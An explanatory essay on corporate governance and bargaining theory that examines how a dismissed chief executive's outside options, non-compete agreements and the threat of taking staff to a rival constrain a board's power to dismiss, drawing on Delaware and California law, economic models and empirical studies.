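# How a dismissed leader's outside options, and the threat to take staff to a rival, limit a board's power to dismiss

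## What a board can take away from a leader and what it cannot

A company's board can normally dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal may not last. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that its board had lost confidence in its chief executive, Sam Altman, and that he would leave. Five days later, the company had agreed to take him back, as Gordon reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023).

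A dismissed leader loses their position but keeps their skill, and still has bargaining power if they can use that skill elsewhere and bring much of the staff along. In economics, a person's *outside option* is the best thing they can do if the present relationship ends. A chief executive's outside option is a competitor's job if they have an offer, but may be retirement if nobody else would hire them.

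### What the removal power covers

A board of directors oversees an organization on behalf of its owners or, in a nonprofit such as the one that governed OpenAI in 2023, its mission. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who have the legal right to make the largest decisions, including whether to replace the chief executive (Hart, *Financial Contracting*, 2001). A principal grants authority to a delegate, who exercises it on the principal's behalf. *Removal power* is the formal right of a principal, such as a board, to end the authority of a leader or other delegate.

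Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Under the next section, officers such as the chief executive, who run the company day to day, serve until a successor takes over, unless they resign or are removed first. The board fills the vacancy unless the company's bylaws provide otherwise.

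Delaware's courts have protected a board's power to dismiss officers even against shareholders. *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), a note by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger on the case of that name, reports that the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have let shareholders remove officers over the board's objection. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a later case in which shareholders had signed a written consent to remove a chief executive, and the court held that only the board has the power to hire and fire officers.

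Shareholders who want to remove a chief executive must therefore persuade the directors or replace them. Section 141 lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove directors, usually without giving a reason. A leader who owns that majority can undo a dismissal by voting out the directors who ordered it. A leader who owns little or none of the company can still threaten to leave and rebuild elsewhere, because that takes no votes.

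A board that dismisses a leader takes away the office and the authority to sign contracts and give orders. It can also cut off access to buildings, accounts and computer systems, and it can usually keep pay that the leader has not yet earned. Much of that pay is often in shares that *vest*, which means the leader earns them gradually and loses the unearned part on leaving. An executive promised 400 shares, 100 a year for four years, who leaves after one year keeps 100 and loses 300, unless the contract lets the rest vest early. James Witz, an employment lawyer at the firm Littler, writes in Chief Executive's *When Entire Teams Walk* that companies are adding stock forfeitures, deferred pay and clawbacks (terms that let the employer reclaim pay it has already given) to their contracts to protect against group departures.

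A board that dismisses a leader cannot take away the leader's skill, reputation or relationships, or the loyalty of the staff. Hart distinguishes decisions from actions. The power to decide whether to replace a chief executive can pass from shareholders to creditors, for instance, but only the manager can choose how hard to work. Reputation also stays with the person. An entrepreneur whose project succeeds will do better in future deals, and the investor has no share in that gain. The Delaware Code allows any officer to resign at any time on written notice, so a board can dismiss a chief executive but cannot make one keep working for the company.

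### Why nobody can sign away their own labour

*Human capital* is the skill and knowledge that make a person's work valuable. It is inalienable, meaning that nobody can sell or seize it as they could a machine. People can promise to keep working, but they cannot bind themselves never to stop. Hart and Moore (1994) built a theory of lending on this limit in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*.

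In the working paper of the same title, Hart and Moore (1991) describe an entrepreneur who has a good project but too little money. An investor pays for the machines, and the entrepreneur promises a series of payments from the project's income. If the entrepreneur walks away, the worst penalty is losing the machines to the investor. The entrepreneur cannot be jailed or forced to work, and the investor cannot seize the entrepreneur's savings.

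The investor can then use the machines without the entrepreneur or bargain to get the entrepreneur back. In the model, the investor receives either what the machines would yield without the entrepreneur or half of what the project would still earn with the entrepreneur, whichever is larger. The share is half because the model assumes that the two sides have equal bargaining power. A promise to pay the investor more than this is not credible, because the entrepreneur would gain by quitting and renegotiating.

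Suppose the project earns 10 a year and the machines are worthless without the entrepreneur. The entrepreneur can credibly agree to pay the investor 8 this year and keep 2, since the investor could seize the whole 10 if the entrepreneur did not pay. The same bargain would not hold over two years, because at the start of the second year the entrepreneur could threaten to quit and would get 5 for that year instead of 2.

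The investor does better when the machines are useful without the entrepreneur. In a project that earns 10 a year for three years, the investor can count on at most 15 of the 30 if the machines could earn 4 a year without the entrepreneur, and at most 18 if they could earn 6. Hart and Moore note that the investor might bring in a new entrepreneur to run the machines, and the replacement's wages would come out of the returns.

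A board is in a similar position to that investor, except that the board itself ends the relationship. After a dismissal, it still holds the company's property and can appoint a successor. If the successor can earn the company nearly as much as the old leader did, the board has little reason to reconsider. If not, it may have to bargain with the old leader to return.

The basic model strengthens the investor's position by assuming that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the machines. Few chief executives are that dependent on one company. Hart and Moore relax the assumption roughly, by letting the entrepreneur buy similar machines with another lender's money. In the extreme case, where the machines are easy to replace, the investor can never get more than they would yield without the entrepreneur. In the three-year example, the limit would fall from 15 to 12. Hart and Moore do not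 fully analyze the outside option. The value of leaving for a second investor depends on the chance of later leaving for a third, and so on.

The model also has only one person whose labour matters, whereas a company may have thousands, each of whom can quit. That adds to what a board could lose, but it also limits the leader, because neither the leader nor the company owns the staff. A leader's threat to take them rests on a prediction about what they will choose.

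### What a departing leader may take along

A departing leader may take their own work, other staff, and customers or know-how. Employers use contracts to try to keep each of these.

A *non-compete agreement* restricts the leader's own work. It prohibits a departing worker from starting or joining a competing firm for a period of time, often within a set area (Starr, *Noncompete Clauses*, 2023). A sales director who has signed one might have to wait a year before joining a rival in the same city. The agreement's *enforceability*, meaning how far courts will uphold it, still depends on the state in America. Most states have traditionally decided case by case, weighing the harm to workers and to competition against the firm's need to protect its business. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide, but it formally withdrew the rule in February 2026, after district courts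 had found that the rule exceeded the agency's powers, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

Other people may leave one at a time or together. A *lift-out* is the hiring of a whole working team from another organisation without buying that organisation, as when a bank hires all nine members of a competitor's bond-trading desk. In Littler's 2026 survey of employers, which Witz cites, 18 per cent of responding businesses had seen coordinated departures to competitors in the past year. Littler earns fees from such disputes, so the figure deserves some caution, but it suggests that lift-outs are not confined to a few famous cases.

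It is harder to tell whether customers and know-how belong to the company or to the person. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a *trade secret* is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A paint maker's unpublished formula is an example, and an employee who memorises it does not come to own it. However, the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western United States, excludes the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" that an employee develops at work. A chemist who leaves may therefore use the skills the job taught for developing paint, but not the secret formula. The statute also lets rivals work out the formula independently or by analysing the paint.

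In *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants*, Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2021) used 2017 surveys of 33,637 American workers and 1,855 firms to measure how common the main contract terms are.

| What may leave | Contract term | Workers who reported one | Main weakness for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's own work | Non-compete agreement | 22% | It runs for a limited time, often covers only local rivals, and some courts will not enforce it |
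| Colleagues | Non-recruitment agreement | 24% | The employer must prove that the leaver solicited them |
| Customers | Non-solicitation agreement | 28% | The employer must prove solicitation, and courts argue over what counts |
| Know-how | Non-disclosure agreement | 57% | The employer must prove misuse of the information |

These terms tend to appear together. About 18 per cent of workers had all four, 26 per cent had only a non-disclosure agreement, and 38 per cent had none. The sample was not random, because the workers were visitors to a salary-comparison website. Balasubramanian and his co-authors did weight it to match the population on income, age and some other traits. The sample covers all ranks, so it is a better guide to the staff who might follow a leader than to leaders.

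Rank seems to affect how much people are paid for these promises. The published version of the study, *Employment Restrictions on Resource Transferability and Value Appropriation from Employees* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2024), found that employees with all four terms earned 5.4 per cent less than those with only a non-disclosure agreement, and that workers with little bargaining power accounted for the gap. In the 2021 version, top managers with all four terms earned more. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a leader in demand can get paid for giving up part of an outside option, while junior staff often cannot.

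### When the threat bites

A leader's threat to leave and rebuild limits a board only if the law allows the move, staff will follow, and someone will pay for them.

Besides the leader's own contract, the legal condition covers any non-competes signed by the employees who follow, and the risk that the new employer will face a trade secret claim. Witz warns in *Chief Executive* that people who solicit colleagues or clients before they leave may breach their fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty they owe the company, even if they have signed no enforceable restriction. But legal barriers often make a move more expensive without preventing it. Only about half of the employers in Littler's survey who faced coordinated departures took legal action against employees, and Witz notes that some companies hire teams knowing they may have to pay damages, because they expect the growth to be worth more.

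Staff who are free to follow a dismissed leader may still choose to stay. They would give up unvested shares and a familiar workplace by leaving, and some may prefer the company to its former leader. If nobody follows, the company loses one person's labour, which is the case Hart and Moore describe, and a capable successor may make up for most of the loss.

A team that follows a dismissed leader needs wages at once, and usually equipment and customers soon after. The money may come from investors in a new firm or from an established rival, for whom hiring a team can be quicker and cheaper than buying a company. Staff have reason to hesitate until they know who will employ them, as does a backer until it knows who will come. A *standing offer*, an open promise by a rival or partner to hire a leader and often any staff who follow, removes the staff's doubt. Microsoft made such an offer in November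 2023. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, a set of messages published by Altman and Taylor, Altman recalled that Microsoft's executives had been "ready to welcome all of us".

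## How an outside option changes the decision to dismiss

A board that fears losing its staff has to weigh what it would gain from a new leader against what it could lose in an exodus. Let G be the gain: how much more the company would be worth under a successor, after severance pay and the usual disruption of a handover. Let p be the chance of an exodus and C its cost. Dismissal makes sense only if

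G > p × C

Suppose a new leader would bring a gain, G, of 10, and an exodus of staff would cause a loss, C, of 40. The board should dismiss the current leader if the chance of an exodus is below G divided by C, which here is 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 8, which is less than the gain, but at 30 per cent it is 12, which is more.

The cost also depends on where staff go. The company loses their work even if they scatter to other industries, but if they join a competitor, it also faces a stronger rival. If the rival's gain would cost the company another 20, C rises to 60 and the limit falls to about 17 per cent. A board that put the chance of an exodus at 20 per cent would then keep a leader it would otherwise have dismissed.

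A staff walkout can harm a company even if nobody joins a rival. Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, removed its chief executive about a decade before a second dispute brought the company to court. According to the judge's opinion, which the Delaware Courts published in April 2026, the chief executive fought the earlier removal by leading a weeks-long employee walkout and customer boycott that nearly destroyed the company. He later returned to the job, and a new board dismissed him again. The court held that this board had acted within its authority and in good faith, according to *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Goodwin.

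A board can also offer a leader money to leave without recruiting colleagues. Suppose G is 10, C is 40 and the chance of an exodus is 40 per cent. The expected cost of an exodus is then 16, so an outright dismissal would leave the board 6 worse off. If the board instead paid the leader 6 to leave and promise not to recruit, and the promise cut the chance of an exodus to 5 per cent, the expected cost would fall to 2 and the board would be 2 better off. How much a leader can demand, either for leaving on these terms or for staying, depends partly on what they could get elsewhere.

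### Two accounts of the bargain

Suppose a company earns 100 if its leader stays, and the board and the leader must agree on how to divide it. If they part, the leader gets their outside option and the board gets nothing, because it has no usable successor. Economists have two main accounts of the deal they would reach.

In *splitting the difference*, each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of what is left. A leader with an outside option of 30 gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, which makes 65. A leader with an outside option of 70 gets 85. This rule applies the Nash bargaining solution, with each side's outside option as its *disagreement payoff*, or what it gets if the talks fail.

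Under the *outside option principle*, an outside option affects a deal only if it is worth more than what its holder would get without it. Suppose a leader and a board are dividing 100 and, as equally strong bargainers, would each get 50. A leader with an outside option worth 30 might threaten to leave, but the board need not believe it, because the leader would get 50 by staying. If the option were worth 70, the leader would leave for it, so the board would have to offer 70 but would have no reason to offer more.

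| Leader's outside option | Leader's share if they split the difference | Leader's share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

If the two sides split the difference, the leader's share rises by half of any increase in the value of their outside option. A job offer that raises the option from 30 to 40 therefore raises the leader's share by 5. Under the outside option principle, the same offer leaves the share unchanged. Once the option is above 50, however, further increases reduce the board's share by more under the principle than under splitting the difference. An increase from 70 to 80 reduces it by the full 10 instead of 5.

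The principle comes from a model in which the two sides take turns to make offers. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, set out the standard version. One side proposes a division, and the other can accept it or refuse and make a counter-offer. Each refusal shrinks the amount they are dividing, say by 10 per cent. Let x be the share that a proposer can get. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and can get x of an amount that is only 0.9 times as large. The proposer must therefore leave the responder 0.9x, which gives

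1 − x = 0.9x

The proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 52.6 per cent, and the responder gets about 47.4 per cent. Both shares approach 50 per cent as the loss from delay shrinks. A responder with an outside option of 30 gains nothing from it, because the responder can already get 47.4 through the power to refuse and make a counter-offer.

In Hart and Moore's lending model, the investor's option of using the machines without the entrepreneur also matters only when it is worth more to the investor than an equal split.

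Which account fits a dispute better may depend on how the talks could end. If only the leader decides when to walk out, threatening to take a poor outside option is not credible. If the talks might collapse by accident, for example because staff lose patience and leave, both sides must consider what they would be left with, even if neither would choose to stop talking. Splitting the difference then makes more sense. A dispute over a dismissal can carry the risk of both a deliberate walkout and an accidental collapse.

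### What people did in bargaining experiments

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle against the view that outside options act as disagreement payoffs. Economists had often taken that second view, under which even a poor option should raise its holder's share. Participants bargained by alternating offers, with outside options allocated at random, and could take an option only when responding to an offer. They found that the outside option principle performed well by comparison.

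Between October 2021 and April 2022, Brekke and colleagues ran a similar test with more extreme options. They recruited 264 students at a business school in Oslo, and 136 of them played games with outside options. Each pair bargained over 80 units, and each player had an outside option worth either 20 or 60. If a responder took the outside option, the proposer got nothing. The total and the options shrank by 10 per cent after every round. Some players received their options at random, while others earned them by translating strings of letters into numbers.

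When both players had an option of 20, responders got 48 per cent of the total if the options were random and 47 per cent if they were earned, very close to the 47.4 per cent in the model. When the responder had 60 and the proposer had 20, responders got 70 per cent in both versions, a little less than the 75 per cent that their option was worth. Whether players had earned their options made no significant difference.

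Brekke and colleagues take these results as support for the outside option principle. However, splitting the difference gives almost the same shares in these matches if both players' options count as disagreement payoffs. The responder would get 50 per cent when both players have 20, and 75 per cent when the responder has 60 and the proposer has 20. The Oslo results therefore confirm that a strong option helps, but they are weaker evidence against splitting the difference.

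The result was more surprising in the reverse match, where responders with 20 faced proposers with 60. These responders should have received only 25 per cent under either account, but they got 52 per cent with random options and 42 per cent with earned ones. The proposers' option may have done so little for them because they could not use it straight away. They had to wait for a refusal and a counter-offer, and the responder might opt out first and leave them with nothing. Likewise, a dismissed leader with a signed job offer may be in a much stronger position than one who expects to raise money for a new company in six months, even if the new company would eventually be worth more.

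Responders also took their outside option in 26 per cent of games with random options and 41 per cent of games with earned ones. In theory none should, because the proposer can always offer enough to keep the responder and still have something left. The rate was highest when the responder's option was worth 60 and the proposer's 20, at 47 per cent with random options and 58 per cent with earned ones. Brekke and colleagues suggest that many proposers thought it unfair for one player to get three quarters, so they offered a more even split and hoped the other would accept. A board could make the same mistake by offering a leader what it considers fair when a rival would pay more.

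In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) gave pairs of people in Paris and Tokyo, almost all students, five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. The players could send messages and proposals at any time, rather than in a fixed order. Over 12 situations, the researchers varied how much each player could earn and what each would get without a deal.

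The most common agreement was an equal split of the money. On average, agreements came closest to a rule called *deal-me-out*, which picks the split nearest to equality that leaves neither side worse off than it would be with no deal. The Nash solution matched the agreements poorly. In the board and leader example, deal-me-out gives the leader 50 in one case and 70 in the other, as the outside option principle does.

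Some players in Paris and Tokyo gave even less weight to their alternatives than the principle implies. In five of the 12 situations, an equal split left one player worse off than walking away, yet a significant fraction of pairs agreed to it. Pairs rarely did so when the split would have given one player at least 62 per cent less than they could have had without a deal.

The outcome also depends on who can leave. In one version of the alternating-offer game, only the responder can opt out. In another, the proposer can also leave after a refusal, so a responder who refuses in order to delay may lose the deal. In theory, the first proposer should do much better in the second version. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, found that first proposers did do much better, after allowing for the many participants who disliked unequal splits.

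The experiments had students divide small sums with strangers, so a wish for equal shares may count for less among directors who have lawyers and a company at stake. But the results give a board some reason not to treat every outside offer as a serious threat. The serious threats are offers that beat the board's own terms and that the leader can accept at once.

### The leader's fear and the board's fear

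A leader with a good outside option does not necessarily pose a serious threat to the company. Two chief executives who could each earn 70 elsewhere, one by running a museum and the other by running a direct competitor, have equally strong positions in a bargain over pay. But if the board dismisses them, only the second adds to the company's losses by strengthening a rival. A leader who plans to retire, and so has no job to go to, can still pose a threat because loyal staff may resign in protest.

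A good outside option can even make a dismissal easier. A chief executive who can quickly find another job has less to fear from losing this one, and may resist less or accept a smaller payment to leave. The board's worry is that the company will be harmed if the leader takes staff and helps a competitor. A non-compete agreement reduces that risk, but it also makes dismissal more painful for the leader.

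Takeovers provide some evidence of how outside options affect a leader's resistance to losing the job. When one company buys another in the same industry, the acquired company's managers may lose their jobs, and a non-compete agreement can then keep them out of the industry they know best. Golubov and Zhong (2024), in *Non-Compete Agreements and the Market for Corporate Control*, found that takeovers within an industry became less common when American states made these agreements easier to enforce. The remaining bids were more likely to be hostile (opposed by the target's management) and less likely to be completed, and buyers paid higher premiums. They conclude that managers resist harder when losing their job would hurt them more.

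The same resistance could appear in a dismissal. If a non-compete cuts the chance of an exodus from 30 to 10 per cent, and an exodus would cost 60, the board's expected loss falls by 12. If the leader then demands 5 more in severance because the non-compete bars them from the industry, the board's net gain falls to 7.

### Why investors want a replaceable founder

A board can also prepare long before it wants to dismiss a leader, by making sure that somebody else could run the company. Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, argues that outside investors gain real control over a young company only once its founder can be replaced. Until then, investors may have enough votes to dismiss the founder, but doing so would destroy most of the value of their investment because nobody else could run the business.

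Rajan describes two stages in the life of an innovative company. In the first, the founder builds something distinctive and, along with a few colleagues, becomes hard to replace. They can then demand much of what the company earns, which makes outsiders reluctant to invest. In the second stage, which Rajan calls standardization, the founder makes the company easier for others to run. A founder who has handled product development, marketing, personnel and finance might divide them into four departments that professional managers could lead. The founder might also introduce information systems for a future chief executive to rely on, and patent inventions that the company had protected only by secrecy.

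In Rajan's model, a chief executive produces V and a replacement would produce a fraction s of that. The investors' outside option is to install the replacement, and the two sides split the difference. The investors get

sV + (V − sV)/2 = (1 + s)V/2

and the chief executive gets (1 − s)V/2. Suppose that V is 100. If a replacement could produce only 20, the investors get 60 and the founder gets 40. If a replacement could produce 80, the investors get 90 and the founder gets 10.

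This result holds only if the two sides split the difference. Under the outside option principle, the investors would get 50 in the first case, since a replacement who produces 20 is no real threat, and 80 in the second. A successor would then add to the board's bargaining power only if they could produce more than half as much as the founder.

Founders have a reason to weaken their own position, because they usually own shares and will eventually want to sell. Buyers will pay more for a company whose future chief executives cannot keep most of its earnings. In the model, a founder with a larger stake standardizes more, but still less than a venture capitalist (an investor in young companies) would like. The venture capitalist can encourage more standardization by releasing money only when the founder reaches milestones such as hiring a chief operating officer.

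Rajan cites research by Kaplan, Sensoy and Stromberg on 50 companies with venture capital. In their early business plans, 46 per cent of the companies said the expertise of their managers or employees set them apart. By the time they went public, or later, only 16 per cent did. Founders were chief executives at 66 per cent of the companies at the business plan stage and at 38 per cent by the first annual report after going public. Rajan contrasts them with fast-growing companies that Bhide studied, which typically started with the founder's savings or money from family and friends. Among those that had passed $500 million in revenue after about ten years, all but one still had the same chief executive involved in management.

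These figures fit the argument but do not show that investors' need for control caused the change. Companies also outgrow their founders, and a business with a distinctive technology may be both more attractive to venture capitalists and easier for a newcomer to run.

A board that can replace the leader may still be unable to replace the team. Rajan warns that managers could walk out with the employees and set up a competitor, "leaving a shell of a company behind". Investors are safer if the company owns something the group cannot take or easily copy, such as a patented technology or a well-known brand. In the dismissal inequality, grooming a successor raises G but may do little to lower p. Patents and brands lower C, because a team that leaves without them is a weaker competitor and the company is left with more.

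Rajan thinks the danger of a team leaving to compete has grown because finance is easier to find, markets are more open, and flexible machinery means a new company can often hire a manufacturer instead of building a factory. A chief executive who holds the team together can therefore claim more of the company's value.

### Dismissals after non-competes became easier to enforce

If boards weigh the harm a departing leader could cause, they should dismiss more leaders, and respond more closely to poor performance, when a stricter law makes that harm less likely. Suppose a new leader would add 4 after a good year, 10 after a bad year and 20 after a terrible one. If the expected harm from dismissal is 18, the board dismisses the leader only after a terrible year. If a stricter law reduces the expected harm to 6, the board also dismisses the leader after a bad year, but still not after a good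 one.

Lin, Peters and Seo (2022), in *Enforceability of Noncompetition Agreements and Forced Turnovers of Chief Executive Officers*, tested this using changes in American state law. States changed their rules on non-competes at different times, so researchers can compare companies in a state that has just changed its rules with companies elsewhere. Such studies often use a score from 0 to 12 for how strictly each state enforces non-competes.

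Lin and colleagues found that when non-competes became easier to enforce, boards were more likely to force out their chief executives, and forced departures depended more on company performance. Both effects were stronger at companies that faced more serious threats from competitors and in industries with a greater risk of *predatory hiring*, in which a firm recruits a competitor's people partly to weaken that competitor. Boards in these settings should worry most about a dismissed leader joining a rival.

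Part of the increase could come from changes in when leaders resign, not from changes in how boards act. A chief executive who expects to be dismissed and has an offer from a rival may resign first, and researchers may then count the departure as voluntary. If a stricter law rules out the rival's offer, the executive may stay until the board acts. Forced departures would then rise even if boards were no more willing to dismiss. The industry results cannot separate the two explanations, because leaders in industries with aggressive recruiting also have the most outside offers to lose.

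Investors also reacted more positively to announcements of a change in chief executive after enforceability had increased. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that boards were making better decisions about whom to replace. Investors may instead have been relieved that the old leader could not join a competitor. That would still suggest that a stronger rival harms the company, but it would be weaker evidence that boards were making better decisions.

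State law is only a rough guide to what individual leaders have agreed to. *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* points out that many workers in states that enforce non-competes have not signed one, while many in other states have. Kini, Williams and Yin (2021) therefore collected American chief executives' agreements by hand for *CEO noncompete agreements, job risk, and compensation*, which covers 1992 to 2014. They found that turnover depended more on performance when the chief executive had signed a non-compete, which agrees with the results based on state law.

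Companies do not adopt non-competes at random, however. Kini and colleagues found them more often at companies that expected greater harm if the chief executive joined a competitor, and less often among chief executives who had more to lose from being unable to move. Bishara, Martin and Thomas (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants*, found that companies were much more likely to use a non-compete if they had used one before, and that longer contracts were more likely to include one. A demanding board might both insist on a non-compete and be quick to dismiss a leader after a bad year, even if the non-compete had no effect on the dismissal.

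To deal with this problem, Kini and colleagues also used changes in state law. That makes their results more convincing but less independent of the results on forced departures, because both studies rely on the same kind of legal change. If something else happened in those states at the same time, it could have biased both sets of results.

Chief executives seem to demand higher pay for giving up their outside options. Kini and colleagues found that total pay and incentive pay were higher for those with more enforceable non-competes. A company may therefore pay for a non-compete every year, though it helps with a dismissal only if the board eventually wants a new leader.

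*CEO Bargaining Power and Compensation* (2022) finds that chief executives' pay rose after state courts rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, especially for those who gained the most freedom to move. Under that doctrine, a company can stop a former employee from taking a job that would inevitably lead them to use its trade secrets. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two can both be true. A chief executive can ask for money in return for signing a non-compete, but gets nothing for a restriction that a court imposes. When the court lifts the restriction, the chief executive has a better outside option and can bargain for more.

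Changes in the law can also affect possible successors. Feng, De Cesari and Stathopoulos (2023), in *Outside employment opportunities and tournament incentives*, found that companies widened the pay gap among their executives when stricter enforcement made it harder to leave, and widened it more in years close to a chief executive's dismissal. They argue that executives who can no longer hope for a job at a competitor need a bigger reward for promotion. A stricter law might therefore give the board a more motivated successor as well as a less dangerous former leader, so some of the extra dismissals could come from a higher G instead of a lower expected cost.

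There are also statistical reasons for caution. Few states made large changes to their rules, so a recession or boom in one of them could noticeably affect the results. And if a new law's effect builds over several years, a state that changed its rules early is a poor comparison for one that changes later, because companies in the early state are still adjusting.

The studies also cover mainly listed companies, and they look at chief executives who might join a competitor without measuring how many employees would follow. A company whose main asset is a team of researchers could face a much larger loss than these results suggest. A non-compete in the leader's contract would not stop the researchers from resigning, and in California, where courts enforce almost none of these agreements, it would probably not stop the leader from joining a rival.

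## What California law lets a dismissed leader do

A chief executive dismissed in California can usually start work for a direct competitor immediately, because the state has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. But she may not take the company's secrets, and if she began building up the competitor while still in office, she and her new employer could owe millions of dollars in damages.

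### The statute and its exceptions

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids a contract to the extent that it stops anyone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". If an employment contract sets a salary, protects confidential information and bars the employee from joining a competitor for a year, only the ban on joining a competitor is void.

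Before 1872, California's courts upheld a promise not to compete if its limits were reasonable. According to Liu's 2020 opinion for the state's Supreme Court in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc*, the commissioners who prepared the state's Civil Code thought that recent decisions had allowed such promises to a "dangerous extent", and criticised two that upheld promises not to run competing boats. The Civil Code set a stricter rule, which legislators moved to the Business and Professions Code in 1941 with nearly the same wording.

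Liu found that the courts had come to apply the rule more strictly to employees' promises than to deals between businesses. They struck down promises not to compete after leaving a job, however reasonable the limits, but usually upheld reasonable business deals, such as a merchant's promise to buy whiskey from only one distillery.

The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. According to the California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code Sections 16600-16607* (2005), the first covers anyone who sells a business's goodwill (the value of its name and customer relationships) and any owner who disposes of their whole stake. A bakery's buyer would get little for the price if the seller could open another one across the street. Departing partners and members of limited liability companies can also agree not to compete.

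These exceptions matter most for founders. A founder who sold a start-up to a larger company and stayed on to run it may have promised the buyer not to compete, and that promise can outlast the job. A board that buys all of a dismissed founder's shares may also be able to get a non-compete in the deal. But the sale has to be genuine. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a California court refused to apply the exception to a doctor whose clinic had made him buy a small block of its shares.

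Some federal judges used to read a further exception into the statute, for agreements that closed off only a small part of a person's trade. The California Supreme Court rejected that exception in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had promised that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served. When Andersen was breaking up in 2002, the bank HSBC offered him a job if he signed a document that released him from the non-compete but also waived his legal claims against Andersen. He refused, Andersen fired him and HSBC withdrew its offer. The trial judge upheld the non-compete because it was narrow and left Edwards free to practise accounting. The Supreme Court held that even a narrow non-compete is void unless it fits one of the statute's exceptions.

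Two laws that took effect in January 2024 made the rule harder to avoid. Assembly Bill 1076 wrote the *Edwards* decision into section 16600, as At the Lectern's *Legislature codifies Supreme Court opinion on noncompete agreements* (2023) reported, and required employers to tell employees who had signed a void non-compete that it was void. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), a void contract is unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it. Employers may not try to enforce one, and employees can sue those that do and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Littler's *California Reaches Across State Lines to Invalidate Employee Non-Compete Agreements*.

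Before Senate Bill 699, California courts sometimes declined to strike down non-competes signed in other states, out of respect for those states' laws, according to an article on JD Supra. An employee who signed one in Texas and then moved to California to join a competitor could not be sure of escaping it. California courts now have much less room to defer to another state's law, but a Texas court can still apply Texas law, so the result may depend on which court hears the dispute first.

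Assembly Bill 1076 also extended section 16600 to contracts that the restrained person never signed. A board might have tried to keep its staff by getting a business partner to promise not to hire them. After *Ixchel*, the company could have argued that this was a reasonable deal between businesses. The 2024 wording weakens that argument, because the promise restrains employees who had no say in it.

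### The week before dismissal

Suppose Elena Marsh runs a 300-person robotics company in San Jose. On Monday, a friendly director warns her that the board may dismiss her on Friday. Later on Monday, she meets the head of a competitor to discuss a job. She has done nothing unlawful so far, and she does not have to tell the board about the meeting.

The leading case on preparing to compete before resigning is *Bancroft-Whitney Co. v. Glen* (Mosk, 1966), which concerned the president of a law-book publisher. The California Supreme Court held that an officer may make such preparations while still employed. The officer need not disclose them unless silence would harm the company. Whether the officer has breached a duty depends on what the preparations were.

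Judson Glen, the president of Bancroft-Whitney, signed a contract in November 1961 to run a new western division for a rival publisher, Matthew Bender & Company. While still president, he arranged for three of his senior colleagues to meet the rival's head at a hotel in Carmel, where they signed employment contracts that Glen had drafted. Glen had brought cards listing the names and salaries of 56 Bancroft-Whitney editors. He and two of the managing editors used them to choose 14 people to approach and suggest a salary for each. On 15 December, Glen resigned together with four senior colleagues and 12 editors.

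Glen had also misled the president of Bancroft-Whitney's parent company. The president had come to San Francisco because he feared a raid on the staff and wanted to raise the editors' pay. Glen told him that he, Glen, would be the first to know about any raid and would presumably report it. Glen also persuaded him to hold back half of each raise until the new year, without mentioning that he hoped to hire some of the editors before then.

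The trial judge found for Glen, but the Supreme Court reversed. Mosk concluded that Glen's actions, taken together, breached his duty to the company. He was especially firm that an officer breaches that duty by giving a competitor a list of the company's best employees, with their pay and advice on what to offer them, even if the salaries are not confidential. The rival was also liable because it had cooperated with Glen and benefited from what he did.

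Marsh could make the same mistakes in the days before her dismissal. If she has already sounded out two engineers for the competitor and the chair of the board asks whether anyone is trying to hire the engineers, a reassuring answer would put her in Glen's position. If she sends the competitor the names and salaries of her eight best engineers, she breaches her duty whatever she told the chair.

On Thursday she might copy design files to a personal drive. That would probably breach her confidentiality agreement and, if the designs are trade secrets, could be a step towards misappropriating them. The company may also have a claim under California's computer-access law. In *Guild Mortgage v. CrossCountry Mortgage* (May 2026), the Court of Appeal allowed such a claim to go ahead whether or not the copied information was a trade secret, according to California Employment Law Report's *Poaching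 Employees, Customers, and Pipelines* (2026).

Guild, a mortgage lender, alleged that a competitor had spent 18 months working with a Guild branch manager and other Guild staff to move a branch's employees, customers and pending loans to itself. Nearly all of the branch's dozens of employees resigned. An arbitrator ordered the branch manager alone to pay more than $10.6 million. Guild then sued the competitor. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Court of Appeal reinstated it. The court rejected the competitor's argument that a branch manager is too junior to owe fiduciary duties, because Guild had trusted him to run the branch and supervise its staff. It added that all employees owe their employer loyalty while employed.

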